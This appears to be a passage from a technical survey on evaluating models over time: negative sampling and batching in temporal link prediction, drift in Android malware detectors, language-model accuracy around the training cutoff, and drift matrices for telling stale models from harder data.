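They tested five neural models and both versions of EdgeBank with each kind. The table gives their AUCs for the Enron e-mails. (TGAT, which the earlier sections did not cover, combines a node's past contacts by attention.)

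| Method | Random | Historical | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAWN | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| TGN | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| EdgeBank, windowed | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| EdgeBank, unlimited | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| DyRep | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TGAT | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

CAWN ranks first in one test, sixth with historical negatives, and last with inductive negatives, although all three tests use the same real events. Newer models now outperform most of these, so the ranking itself matters less than how easily it changed.

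A historical negative can be any training edge that is absent at the moment being tested, including a recurring edge that will be active again an hour later, so "historical" is broader than "past-only". According to Romero and colleagues' edge counts, 96% of the training edges in the UCI messages never return, compared with 14% in the UN votes. Historical negatives for UCI therefore mostly test whether a model rejects pairs that have stopped messaging, while those for the UN votes mostly test whether it can tell a pair's active years from its inactive ones.

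Inductive negatives can create a decline during the test. At the start of the test period, too few new edges have occurred to supply all the negatives, so Poursafaei and colleagues use random negatives for the rest. (Their formula would also allow edges from later in the test, but this early shortage suggests that they used only edges that had already occurred.) In the ten-day example, the negatives on days 7 to 9 all have to be random, because the first inductive negative, D→B, becomes available on day 10.

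On the Enron data, about 20% of the inductive negatives were random replacements. EdgeBank with unlimited memory gets an AUC of 0.85 against random negatives and 0.48 when every negative is in its memory. Its AUC should therefore fall from about 0.85 to about 0.48 as the replacements run out, even if repeated pairs remain the same share of real events. A tester who plotted only this curve could easily conclude that the old pairs had become less useful.

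In the Social Evolution data, 85% of the inductive negatives were random, and TGN's AUC was 0.95 with all three kinds of negatives. Poursafaei and colleagues attribute the small effect on this dataset to the random replacements. Another likely reason is that the network has only 74 people and 4,486 of the 5,402 possible ordered pairs occur at some point, so a random negative is usually an old pair.

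In a dense network, a random negative can also be a real event. Most implementations did not check for this in 2022, though Poursafaei and colleagues did in their own experiments. The UN votes average about 14,400 events a year among 201 countries, so about 36% of the 40,200 ordered pairs have a real event in an average year. If 36% of the supposed negatives are real and no model can distinguish them from the positives, even a perfect model gets an AUC of 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82. This maximum falls as the network becomes denser, so a perfect model would seem to get worse.

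### What negatives with the same source cannot test

Even with a collision check, random negatives don't directly test how a model ranks links from different sources. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a payment network in which account A has often sent money to B but has long been inactive, while C has rarely paid D but is now making many transfers. A fraud team deciding which transfer to expect next needs to compare A→B with C→D, but the random negatives for C→D also have C as their source.

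Let λ_u(t) be the rate at which source u starts events at time t, and π_uv(t) the probability that such an event goes to v. The rate of events from u to v is then:

λ_uv(t) = λ_u(t) × π_uv(t)

Suppose A makes one transfer every 100 days and sends 90% of them to B, while C makes ten a day and sends 30% to D. The rates are 0.009 transfers a day for A→B and 3 a day for C→D.

The argument that training ignores the first factor has four steps:

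1. With equal numbers of positives and negatives and the usual training loss, the best possible score for an event is the logarithm of its frequency among the positives divided by its frequency among the negatives.
2. Among the positives, the frequency of (u, v, t) is p(u, t) × π_uv(t), where p(u, t) is the frequency of events from u at time t.
3. Among the random negatives, it is p(u, t) × q(v), because the tester copies the source and time from a real event and draws the destination separately, with probability q(v).
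4. The factor p(u, t) cancels, so the best score is log π_uv(t) − log q(v).

If every destination is equally likely to be chosen as a replacement, the best score ranks A→B (0.9) above C→D (0.3), although C→D is more than 300 times as likely to happen. Zhang and colleagues add that a trained network may still store information about activity. Their proof shows only that using this information to compare sources does not improve the network's results in training.

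Historical and inductive negatives replace the whole edge, so their sources usually differ from the real edge's source. The best score for such a test includes the source's activity, log λ_u(t), but also depends on how often the tester picks each pair as a negative. Adding the source's activity therefore does not always produce the best score.

To measure the effect of the missing factor, Zhang and colleagues estimated each source's rate, λ_u(t), from its past events, giving recent ones more weight. The estimate has fewer than 20 learned parameters, fitted to both the times when sources acted and the gaps in between. They then added β × log λ_u(t) to the scores of already trained models, choosing β on validation data. The table gives the average precision (in percent) against historical negatives for TPNet, a neural model that uses counts of walks through past events.

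| Dataset | TPNet alone | With source activity |
|---|---|---|
| UN trade | 62.90 | 88.17 |
| Flights | 69.18 | 83.91 |
| MOOC | 93.30 | 99.42 |
| UN votes | 65.02 | 66.76 |
| US Congress | 73.16 | 73.72 |
| Canadian Parliament | 75.19 | 75.19 |

The 25-point gain on UN trade is the largest against historical negatives and comes from a single training run. A broader comparison tested four models on five other datasets, and all 20 combinations improved, by up to 16.39 points. The term helps little or not at all on the three political datasets. Their coarse timestamps can't fully explain this, because the UN trade data are also yearly.

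The gains depend on negatives whose sources differ from those of the real events. With random negatives, tuning on the validation data gave β = 0, which removes the activity term, in 123 of 130 cases for Zhang and colleagues' own model. On the MOOC data, forcing the term into the score lowered average precision against random negatives, although the term can't change the order of one student's candidate items. It raises the scores of a busy student's real and made-up events equally, so some of the made-up events outrank a quiet student's real ones when the tester ranks a whole batch together.

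A high score against historical negatives doesn't necessarily mean that a model can predict who will receive a message. On the UCI messages, the activity estimate alone got an average precision of 91.8%, compared with 86.3% for TPNet and 81.6% for DyGFormer, even though it gives all of a sender's possible recipients the same score. It probably does well because many of the old pairs involve students who are no longer active. Historical negatives largely test whether a model can identify who is active, so random negatives are also needed to test whether it can predict the recipient.

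A test with random negatives can hide changes over time in anything that a positive and its negatives share, such as the sender or the timestamp. Suppose half the students stop writing in June. All the events in the test then come from students who still write, so a model that keeps giving high scores to messages from the others isn't penalized, and its curve stays level. Because a positive and its negatives also share a timestamp, the test can't show whether a model expected the whole network to go quiet over a holiday. A tester can check this by using negatives from other times or, if the model predicts rates, by comparing the predicted number of messages with the real one.

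### Batches that cover a second or two months

The time that a batch of 200 events covers depends on how busy the network is. *From Link Prediction to Forecasting* (Lampert, Blöcker and Scholtes, 2026) shows how much this can vary in the Enron e-mails. In the test set, 1,705 events share a single timestamp and are spread over nine batches, on which all the models do much worse. The second half of the test period lasts 117 days but has only five batches, the longest covering 73 days. An average over batches therefore gives that single timestamp almost twice as much weight as the whole second half.

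The batch size also determines how far ahead a model has to predict. In the Myket data, where installations occur about every 30 seconds, a batch of 120 installations covers about an hour and a batch of 2,880 about a day. If installations became twice as frequent, the same batches would cover half as much time. The model's memory would be more recent, and its score could rise even if the model had not improved.

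Larger batches withhold more of the recent events, but they affect some models more than others. Lampert and colleagues tested the same trained models with batches of 200 and 800. On Wikipedia edits, JODIE's AUC fell from about 0.82 to 0.77 with the larger batches, while DyGFormer's stayed at about 0.80, so their ranking reversed. JODIE updates its memory only after each batch, whereas DyGFormer looks up past events by their timestamps and can therefore use earlier events from the same batch.

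When timestamps are coarse, processing data in batches can leak information. An average year of UN votes fills about 72 batches, and a model with a memory stores the earlier batches before it scores the later ones, so it predicts some of a year's votes from other votes in the same year. The leak is larger in years with more events. When the model scores a batch, it has on average a quarter of that year's events in memory if the year fills two batches, and almost half if it fills 72.

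Lampert and colleagues propose windows of equal duration instead, with no memory updates inside a window. With one window per year, the AUCs of the three models with a memory (JODIE, DyRep and TGN) fell by 27% to 28% on the UN votes, while those of the six other methods stayed the same or rose by up to 7%. As a check, they shuffled the events within each time step. Shuffling substantially lowered the scores with batches but not with windows, which suggests that the models had been using the file's order of events within a time step, which has no chronological meaning.

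With 48-hour windows on the Enron e-mails, eight of nine methods scored 4% to 18% higher than with batches. The new procedure gives quiet periods more weight and changes which events are in memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributes to the higher scores. On Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts, which arrive more evenly, the scores changed by less than 1%.

### Several events with the same timestamp

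Updating the memory after every event avoids long batches, but it can leak information when several events happen at once. Qarkaxhija and Scholtes measured this leakage by adding a third schedule to their comparison of event-by-event and batch updates. Under the third schedule, the smoothed-count model can use only events with earlier timestamps. The table gives the model's MRR in percent.

| Dataset | After every event | Only events with earlier timestamps | Batches of 200 |
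|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | 86.83 | 53.50 | 52.46 |
| Wikipedia edits | 82.84 | 82.84 | 74.08 |
| UCI messages | 51.57 | 51.43 | 38.55 |
| LastFM | 32.84 | 32.78 | 16.60 |
| Flights | 89.99 | 88.94 | 89.95 |
| WikiLink | 67.97 | 56.25 | 58.01 |

The fall of 33 points on Enron comes from the way the dataset records e-mails. Lampert and colleagues explain that an e-mail to several people becomes several events with the same timestamp, one per recipient. Each timestamp has 5.5 events on average. If a manager writes to B, C and D, a model that updates after every event has already processed B when it predicts C, and both B and C when it predicts D. The smoothed-count model also stores which recipients tend to follow one another, so it can complete a familiar mailing list. Without events from the same timestamp, it has to predict the whole list from earlier e-mails. Wikipedia edits almost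 always have their own timestamp, so excluding simultaneous events doesn't change the results on that dataset.

The last two columns help separate two effects of batching. On Enron, excluding simultaneous events lowers the score almost as much as batching does, so most of the drop from batching probably comes from missing those events. On the UCI messages and LastFM, excluding them hardly matters, but batching lowers the score by 13 and 16 points, mainly because the model lacks recent events from earlier moments.

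Many simultaneous events do not always produce a large leak. The flight data record only the day of each flight, so thousands of events share a timestamp, yet the MRR falls by only one point. Flights tend to repeat from day to day, so the previous days probably provide most of the information that leaks from flights on the same day.

The higher Enron score, 86.83, is the more relevant figure for a program that suggests further recipients after the sender has entered the first one, because the program can use that name. It is misleading for a program that forecasts tomorrow's e-mails, which has no such information. In a comparison over time, if group e-mails become more common, the score after every event could rise even if the model is no better at predicting whom an e-mail will go to before the sender enters any names.

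### A hundred candidates or all of them

In the TGB benchmark, the test on Wikipedia edits ranks the true page against all other possible pages, while the test on Amazon reviews ranks the true product against only 100 sampled ones. Qarkaxhija and Scholtes cite two earlier warnings about such choices. Krichene and Rendle (2020) found that the order of methods can reverse when they are scored on sampled candidates instead of all candidates, and Cornell and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of negatives can change the ranking of temporal link predictors.

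An invented example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose there are 10,000 wrong destinations for every event. Method X puts the true destination first for 10% of events and in place 5,001 for the rest. Method Y always puts it in place 101. If a share s of the wrong destinations ranks above the true one, the expected reciprocal rank among 100 random candidates is about:

[1 − (1 − s)¹⁰¹] / (101 × s)

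| Method | MRR, all candidates | MRR, 100 sampled candidates |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.100 | 0.118 |
| Y | 0.010 | 0.631 |

Method X is ten times as good as Y in the full ranking, but Y is five times as good as X in the sampled ranking. Y ranks only 1% of the wrong destinations above the true one, so a sample of 100 wrong destinations contains one of these on average, and the true destination often comes first or second. On a website that displays ten suggestions, X would include the true destination for one event in ten, while Y would never include it.

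A fixed sample can also hide a decline. If the number of wrong destinations doubles to 20,000 and Y now ranks the true one 201st, its full MRR halves from 0.010 to 0.005. Its sampled MRR stays at 0.631 because 1% of the wrong destinations still rank above the true one. The sampled score accurately reflects that Y beats a random alternative as often as before, but a user would have to go twice as far down the list to find the true destination.

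### What to hold fixed between periods

To compare two periods, such as March and May, a tester should keep these parts of the procedure the same:

- *The negatives.* Both months need the same shares of past-only, recurring and new edges, with random replacements counted separately. Old edges also become staler during the test, so it helps to match negatives on the time since their last event.
- *The memory updates.* Updating at fixed times, such as every hour, keeps the forecast equally long in busy and quiet periods. Events with the same timestamp should enter memory together, unless the real application would receive them one by one.
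- *The candidates.* The number of sampled candidates should stay the same, and so should the rule for choosing them. A full ranking of a few hundred events from each month can reveal an effect of a growing network.

The tester should also score the same saved model under a second procedure. If the model's curve falls under batches of 200 but stays flat under hourly updates, with the same events and negatives, the batches are a more likely cause of the fall than the model's age.

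## Do malware detectors and language models show similar shifts?

Malware detectors are a useful comparison with link predictors because their negative examples are real harmless apps, which nobody has to invent. A false negative is a malicious app that the detector misses, and a false positive is a harmless app that it flags. Most detectors also have no memory that grows during a test, so if their errors change, the cause must be the apps themselves or the way the tester collected and labelled them.

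Language models also stop learning at a fixed date. But most tests of them record only whether an answer is right, so there is much less evidence on whether the kind of error changes.

### Three rules for a fair split

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for testing malware detectors:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If the malicious apps are older, a detector can succeed just by recognising outdated versions of Android's programming interface.
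3. The share of malicious apps in the test must be realistic, which for Android means about 10%.

They applied these rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. One detector they tested, Drebin, adds up weights for features of an app's code and settings, such as the permissions it requests. Drebin's F1 score was 0.85 with random splits, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years.

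Breaking the third rule raised the score again. With the same dates but 90% malicious apps in both the training and the test data, F1 was 0.80. Part of the reason lies in the formula, where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a detector catches half of all malicious apps and flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it produces 50 true positives, 18 false positives and 50 false negatives, so F1 is 0.60. If 900 are malicious, the same detector produces 450 true positives, 2 false positives and 450 false negatives, so F1 is 0.67.

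A faulty split does not always flatter a detector. When Kan and colleagues broke the second rule, Drebin's F1 fell to 0.30.

### Area under time

To summarise a detector's monthly scores s₁, s₂ and so on up to month N, Kan and colleagues use the *area under time* (AUT):

AUT = [(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ + s₃)/2 + …] / (N − 1)

This is the trapezoid rule, which averages the scores from each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. For F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the pairs average 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7. Reversing the scores also gives 0.7, so a detector that is getting worse can have the same AUT as one that is improving. The order affects the AUT only because the first and last months count half as much as the others.

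Each month's F1 also counts equally, however few apps the month has. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examines what seems to be the same dataset, judging by its size and dates, and finds only 75 apps in December 2016. About eight of them would be malicious, yet that month counts as much as one with 5,500 apps.

Kan and colleagues acknowledge that AUT can hide what happens in particular periods, so they also compute it for shorter windows. The table compares Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

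| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The overall figures are almost equal, but the neural network was better only in the second year. Even a year can be too long a window, since Drebin's AUT fell from 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 0.14 in the fourth.

AUT can also hide which kind of error a detector makes, because F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally. Over the 48 months, Drebin made 3,201 false positives and 13,251 false negatives when 10% of its training apps were malicious. With 55%, it made 12,053 false positives and 10,409 false negatives, but its AUT only rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

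By a rough estimate from the published counts, Drebin's error rates rose for both malicious and harmless apps. According to Chow and colleagues, the dataset has 500 malicious and 5,000 harmless apps a month in 2017 and 2018, which leaves about 69,500 test apps for 2015 and 2016. If 10% of those were malicious, Drebin missed about 53% of malicious apps in those two years and 79% in 2017 and 2018, while the share of harmless apps it flagged rose from about 1.0% to 2.2%.

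Other file types gave different results. A detector for PDF files got only slightly worse over ten weeks, which may be too short a period for much to change. A detector for Windows programs got worse in January 2018 and then levelled off. But malware that was harder to detect had been deliberately added to the 2018 data, which explains at least part of the drop.

### LAMDA: more misses, few false alarms

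A much longer record shows a clearer change in the kind of error. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They labelled the apps with VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. They counted an app as harmless if no program flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and discarded the apps in between.

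The study trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year to measure performance on apps from the same period. The near test period is 2016 to 2017, and the far one is 2018 to 2025. The table gives the average results, in percent, for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees.

| | Same period | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.49 | 59.48 | 47.24 |
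| Accuracy | 97.74 | 85.83 | 83.94 |
| Malicious apps missed | 1.74 | 50.51 | 64.10 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.69 | 1.85 | 1.30 |

(The paper's text gives the first miss rate as 1.47%, but its tables have 1.74%, which fits the 98.26% of malicious apps that the detector caught.)

At first, LightGBM made both kinds of error at similar rates. In the far period, it missed almost two thirds of malicious apps but flagged only about 1.3% of harmless ones. Accuracy fell by only 14 points because most of the test apps were harmless and the detector still classified nearly all of those correctly. The other three detectors had similar error rates in the far period, missing 64% to 70% of malicious apps and flagging 1.1% to 1.7% of harmless ones.

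The starting score is somewhat inflated. The held-out apps from December 2013 are older than most of the training apps from 2014, so half of that test breaks the first TESSERACT rule.

The detector also failed more suddenly than the averages suggest. The near period has only two years, and its F1 has a standard deviation of 28 points. If most of that spread comes from the difference between the years, F1 was about 88% in 2016 and 31% in 2017. F1 partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, then dropped again between 2023 and 2024.

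That last drop is harder to interpret, because malicious apps almost disappear from the dataset, falling from 41,648 in 2022 to 794 in 2024 and 23 in 2025. If a detector flagged 1.3% of the 44,640 harmless apps from 2025, it would make about 580 false positives, and its F1 would be only 7% even if it caught all 23 malicious apps. The false-negative and false-positive rates don't depend on the proportion of malicious apps, so they are better evidence of how the errors changed, although the false-negative rate for 2025 is based on just 23 apps.

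### Why the misses grew and the false alarms did not

Haque and colleagues suggest that false positives stayed rare because harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. But *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same authors, compared each year's apps with those from 2013 and found that the harmless apps had drifted more, especially in the pattern of calls between their functions.

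A more likely explanation is that these detectors mainly recognise the signs of old malware. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) describes malware that once sent stolen data by text message and later used an encrypted web connection. Suppose a detector gives an app 3 points if it can send text messages and 2 if it reads the phone's identity number, and flags any app with at least 4 points. The old version gets 5 points. The new version gets only 2 and escapes detection, because it no longer sends texts and the detector gives no points for encrypted connections. New harmless apps also have features that earn no points, but the detector is right not to flag them. Both classes can therefore drift a lot while only the number of missed malware apps increases.

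The origin of the apps may also keep false positives low. LAMDA takes its apps from AndroZoo, an archive in which about 95% of harmless apps but only 30% of malicious ones are from Google Play, so a detector can do well by recognising apps from that store. Chow and colleagues tested this with a detector called HCC. Its F1 was 0.94 when all the harmless apps were from Google Play and all the malicious ones from other stores, in both training and test data. When they swapped the stores in the test data only, F1 fell to 0.08.

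The threshold also contributes to the misses. In LAMDA's far period, the neural network had an average AUC of 0.84 but caught only 36% of malicious apps. It still ranked most malicious apps above most harmless ones, but many malicious apps scored below a threshold that had suited the apps of 2013 and 2014.

### Retraining can reverse the errors

The *CITADEL* study used the LAMDA apps to test detectors with and without updates. All were first trained on data from 2013, then tested on each month from July 2014 to January 2025. With updates, each detector selected 400 apps a month and was retrained using their correct labels. The table shows results, in percent, for CITADEL and an earlier detector by Chen, Ding and Wagner.

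| Detector | Updates | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | none | 83.5 | 1.7 | 22.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | monthly | 2.5 | 89.8 | 43.0 |
| CITADEL | none | 74.8 | 2.9 | 30.9 |
| CITADEL | monthly | 24.0 | 2.3 | 77.7 |

The older detector missed most malware when it wasn't updated. Updating it nearly doubled its F1 and let it catch almost all malware, but it also flagged nine out of ten harmless apps, which would make it useless on a phone. Two simpler detectors, one linear and one built from decision trees, also flagged about 92% of harmless apps after monthly retraining.

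These figures show that regular retraining can replace one kind of error with the other. They are averages over the whole test, so they don't show whether the false positives increased gradually or were there from the first update. CITADEL, however, reduced both kinds of error, with misses falling by two thirds and false positives falling slightly.

One possible cause is the mix of apps used for retraining. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malicious apps in Drebin's training data from 10% to 95%, its false negatives fell from 13,251 to 5,878, while its false positives rose from 3,201 to 48,891. The apps that a detector selects for labelling are also not a random sample. In the example above, if most of the selected apps with encrypted connections are malicious, retraining might give that feature 4 points, and the detector would then flag every harmless app that uses them.

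The long time span can't be the whole explanation. Haque and colleagues also made a second dataset from the LAMDA apps, with different features and about 90% harmless apps in most years. On that dataset, the retrained detector by Chen and colleagues flagged only 6.2% of harmless apps, though it missed 57% of malicious ones. On APIGraph, an older dataset covering 2012 to 2018, it flagged 0.4% of harmless apps and missed 10.2% of malicious ones.

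The same method did much better in *McNdroid*, whose apps come from the same archive and years as LAMDA's. With 400 labels a month and features drawn from the apps' code and settings, it had an F1 of 87.0% in the near period and 70.5% in the far one. A detector that flags 90% of harmless apps could reach 87% only if about three quarters of the test apps were malicious. The extreme result in *CITADEL* therefore seems to depend on details of the data or the retraining, and does not show what retraining usually does.

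### Later periods are not always worse

A malware detector does not always get steadily worse as the test apps become newer. Kamol and colleagues collected 858,859 apps, trained six detectors on those from 2013 and tested them on later ones, using the same near and far periods as LAMDA. They described each app by its code and settings, by its behaviour when run in isolation, and by which functions call which. When LightGBM used a combination of these descriptions, its F1 was 92.6% for 2014, 39.7% for the near period and 47.9% for the far one.

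This recovery is weak evidence on its own. The standard deviations are 27 to 29 points. The study also reports whichever way of combining the descriptions worked best in each period, so the near and far scores may come from different models.

The results for code and settings alone are more informative because the inputs stay the same. From the near to the far period, F1 fell and AUC rose for all six detectors. For example, LightGBM's F1 went from 40.3% to 35.7%, while its AUC went from 0.823 to 0.840. Unlike AUC, F1 falls when malicious apps become rarer. If they are as scarce in the last years of this dataset as they are in LAMDA, that could explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. All twelve AUCs are still far below the 2014 values, which were above 0.97.

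The miss rate also levelled off on the APIGraph data. In the *LAMDA* study, LightGBM missed 22% of the malicious apps in that dataset in the first test year, 48% in the second, and an average of 45% over the next four.

One reason for such recoveries is that old malware returns. Malware comes in *families* of closely related versions, and a detector that has learned one version often recognises others. Chow and colleagues measure the share of malicious test apps whose family also occurs in the training data. This share resembles one minus the surprise index, but it counts apps instead of families.

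They used this measure to compare two datasets that both follow the three TESSERACT rules and cover 2014 to 2018. In one, new families steadily replaced old ones. The other, APIGraph, had no clear trend, and all five of their detectors did better on it.

Even the date on which researchers download the apps can affect how well a detector appears to perform. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the first dataset twice, from the archive as it was in 2019 and as it was in 2025. Both versions covered the same years, but the 2025 version had more familiar families in 2017 and 2018. The same detector would probably do better on that version and could seem to age more slowly.

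### Language models before and after their cutoff

A language model's cutoff is the date its training text ends. Its weights stay fixed after that, and unless it can look things up, it has no record of later events. Testers can therefore sort questions by date and compare the model's accuracy before and after the cutoff.

Performance can drop after the training cutoff for two reasons. The training text may contain test questions from before the cutoff and their answers, so the model can repeat answers it could not have worked out. The model may also lack facts it needs for questions from after the cutoff. Programming problems are a good test for memorised answers, because new ones rarely require recent facts. News questions depend much more on recent knowledge.

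Language models' accuracy on programming problems can drop abruptly. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects contest problems with their publication dates. A coding model from DeepSeek did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode published from about September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones. Its accuracy on problems from another site, AtCoder, stayed fairly level. If problems had become harder everywhere, accuracy should have fallen on both sites, so it is more likely that the model had memorised solutions to the earlier LeetCode problems.

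In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) report a subtler sign of memorisation. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training text mostly ended in September 2021, on dated programming problems. The more often a problem from before the cutoff appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, the more likely the models were to solve it, even after allowing for difficulty. This relation disappeared for later problems. If popular problems were simply easier, it should have continued after the cutoff.

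Human contestants' results can help to separate memorisation from changes in difficulty. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place and compared the models with human contestants. They found strong signs that models had seen the problems from AIME 2024, an American competition. The best models also did well on new competitions, so memorisation had inflated their scores but did not account for all of their ability.

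Accuracy on news questions tends to decline gradually instead. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a test with questions generated from each day's news. For events from 2020 to 2024, average accuracy fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. Letting the models look up articles raised their accuracy but did not remove the decline.

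A language model's knowledge could decline gradually before the cutoff even if its training data stops on a single day, because people continue to write about an event long after it happens. Suppose 40% of the text about a typical event appears in the first month and the rest over the next two years. The model would then have seen at most 40% of what people will eventually write about an event that happened one month before the cutoff.

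### Memorised answers, missing facts and kinds of error

Two further tests can help explain a drop in accuracy at the cutoff. The first is to change the numbers or names in old problems without making them harder. If a model solves 80% of old problems, 50% of new ones and 52% of the altered old ones, most of the 30-point gap comes from memorised answers. The second is to give the model the facts it might be missing. If its accuracy on new questions rises to the level for old ones, missing knowledge is the likely cause.

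Accuracy alone can't show whether the kind of error changes. If a country has elected a new leader since the cutoff, a language model may name the old one, much as EdgeBank predicts an edge that no longer occurs. If the model is asked who won an election held after the cutoff, it may invent a winner or say that it doesn't know. Most accuracy scores count all of these as wrong, so a tester would need to record outdated answers, invented answers and "I don't know" separately.

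True-or-false questions allow a closer comparison with malware detection. A model that labels every unfamiliar statement false makes only false negatives, like a detector that clears every app it does not recognise, while a model that labels them all true makes only false positives. If half the statements are true, both models score 50%, so the published declines in accuracy could reflect a shift towards either type of error.

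### Why one future test set is not enough

A low score on recent data does not by itself show that a model has become worse. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) explain why in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*. They distinguish *deterioration*, where the same model does worse on later data than on earlier data, from *adaptation*, where newer training data improve performance on a given test. An invented example shows how easily the two can be confused:

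| Training data | Accuracy on 2019 test | Accuracy on 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2018 | 78% | 78% |
| up to 2022 | – | 83% |

The older model does exactly as well on the 2023 test as it did in 2019, so its five-point gap behind the newer model shows only that newer training data help. With only the 2023 test, the gap could be mistaken for deterioration in the older model.

Agarwal and Nenkova studied English-language tasks in which the right answer does not change over time, such as finding the names in a text. Models deteriorated over time on only some of the tasks, but more recent training data helped in every case.

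The malware studies meet this requirement because they test the same detector on early and late apps. LightGBM's F1 started above 90% in both *LAMDA* and *McNdroid*, so its performance clearly declined. These results don't show how much of the decline comes from outdated knowledge and how much from later apps that would be harder for any detector.

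## How can one tell a stale model from harder data?

In *LAMDA*, an old malware detector missed 64% of much newer malicious apps. The detector's age would explain nearly all of its decline if a detector trained on recent apps missed only 5% of the same apps, but little of it if the recent detector missed 60%.

A model's score may fall over time for at least four reasons, even when the test procedure stays the same. The model may be *stale*, meaning that patterns it learned no longer hold. The later data may be harder for any model. The season may have changed, in which case the score should recover. Or the fall may be due to chance.

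### A matrix of training and test periods

A *drift matrix* has a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. An invented example, with accuracies:

| Trained on data through | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2022 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 2023 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Someone who trains a single model in 2021 sees only the top row, where accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70. In the right-hand column, only the training data differ, and two more years of them add just 0.02. Accuracy still falls from 0.90 to 0.72 on the diagonal, where every model is up to date and is tested on held-out examples, so most of the drop comes from harder data.

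In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) computed such matrices for three datasets. They trained each model on all data up to a cutoff and tested it on every period. They define *decay* as the average of the diagonal minus the average of all cells for later periods, with the sign reversed for error metrics.

- *Yearbook* has 37,921 portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, and the model has to tell male from female students. Convolutional and residual networks, which look for local patterns anywhere in an image, lost the most accuracy (12.3 to 13.9 percentage points). A small network with no built-in assumptions about images lost the least (7.1 points).
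- For 300,000 *Amazon reviews* from 2014 to 2023, the model predicts the star rating from the text. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, got worse by the most. Their squared error, averaged equally over the five ratings, rose by up to 0.128. The smallest rise was 0.043, for a pretrained language model called DeBERTa-v3.
- For *scientific preprints* from 2000 to 2025, the model assigns titles and abstracts to seven subjects. Most models lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points of AUC. The exceptions were two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v3 with 6.5 points and ELECTRA with 7.3.

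Holzinger and Colletti conclude that models built to pick up fine detail learn features specific to their period, which go out of date first. The evidence for this is mixed. The two larger versions of the plain image network lost 12.2 and 12.7 points, about as much as the smallest convolutional network, so size may matter as much as design. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the model families for size or run formal significance tests.

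On Yearbook, the six convolutional and residual networks lost the most accuracy but were still the six most accurate models on later portraits. Part of the difference in decay arises because a weak model starts closer to chance, so its accuracy has less room to fall. Guessing gets 50% on this task, and the small plain network started at about 69%. It lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, compared with about 32% for the largest convolutional network.

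The order of the families also depends on the cutoff. The table shows how many points of accuracy each family lost on the portraits after two of the cutoffs. Negative values are gains.

| Model family on Yearbook | Loss after 1944 | Loss after 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 16.7 | −5.3 |
| Residual networks | 16.2 | −1.4 |
| Plain networks | 12.4 | −4.8 |
| Vision transformers | 20.3 | −5.9 |
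| Pretrained models with frozen weights | 21.4 | −4.4 |

After 1944, the pretrained models lost the most performance, although they decayed less than the convolutional networks over all cutoffs. After 1978, every model family did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. A model with fixed weights can't improve over time, so the later portraits must have been easier. Measured decay therefore reflects both how stale the model is and how much the periods differ in difficulty.

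The average also mixes in the effect of small training sets. A model trained only on portraits from 1905 contributes 103 later years, while one trained through 2012 contributes a single year. The 1905 models all scored about 50% on later portraits, but staleness hardly explains this, because they had too little data to learn much that could go out of date.

Leakage also affects the text results. Most of the text models build on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so even a model with a cutoff of 2000 was indirectly exposed to the vocabulary of later papers. Holzinger and Colletti cite this vocabulary as a reason the losses on preprints were small.

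### Dividing by the accuracy of a fresh model

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn the comparison within a column into a ratio. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ, then:

ratio = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

The ratio divides the old model's accuracy on the target period by the accuracy of a fresh model trained on that period. In the invented matrix, the old model scores 0.70 on 2023 and the fresh one scores 0.72. The ratio is 0.97, so staleness explains little of the fall from 0.90. If the fresh model had scored 0.90, the ratio would be 0.78 and staleness would explain the whole fall.

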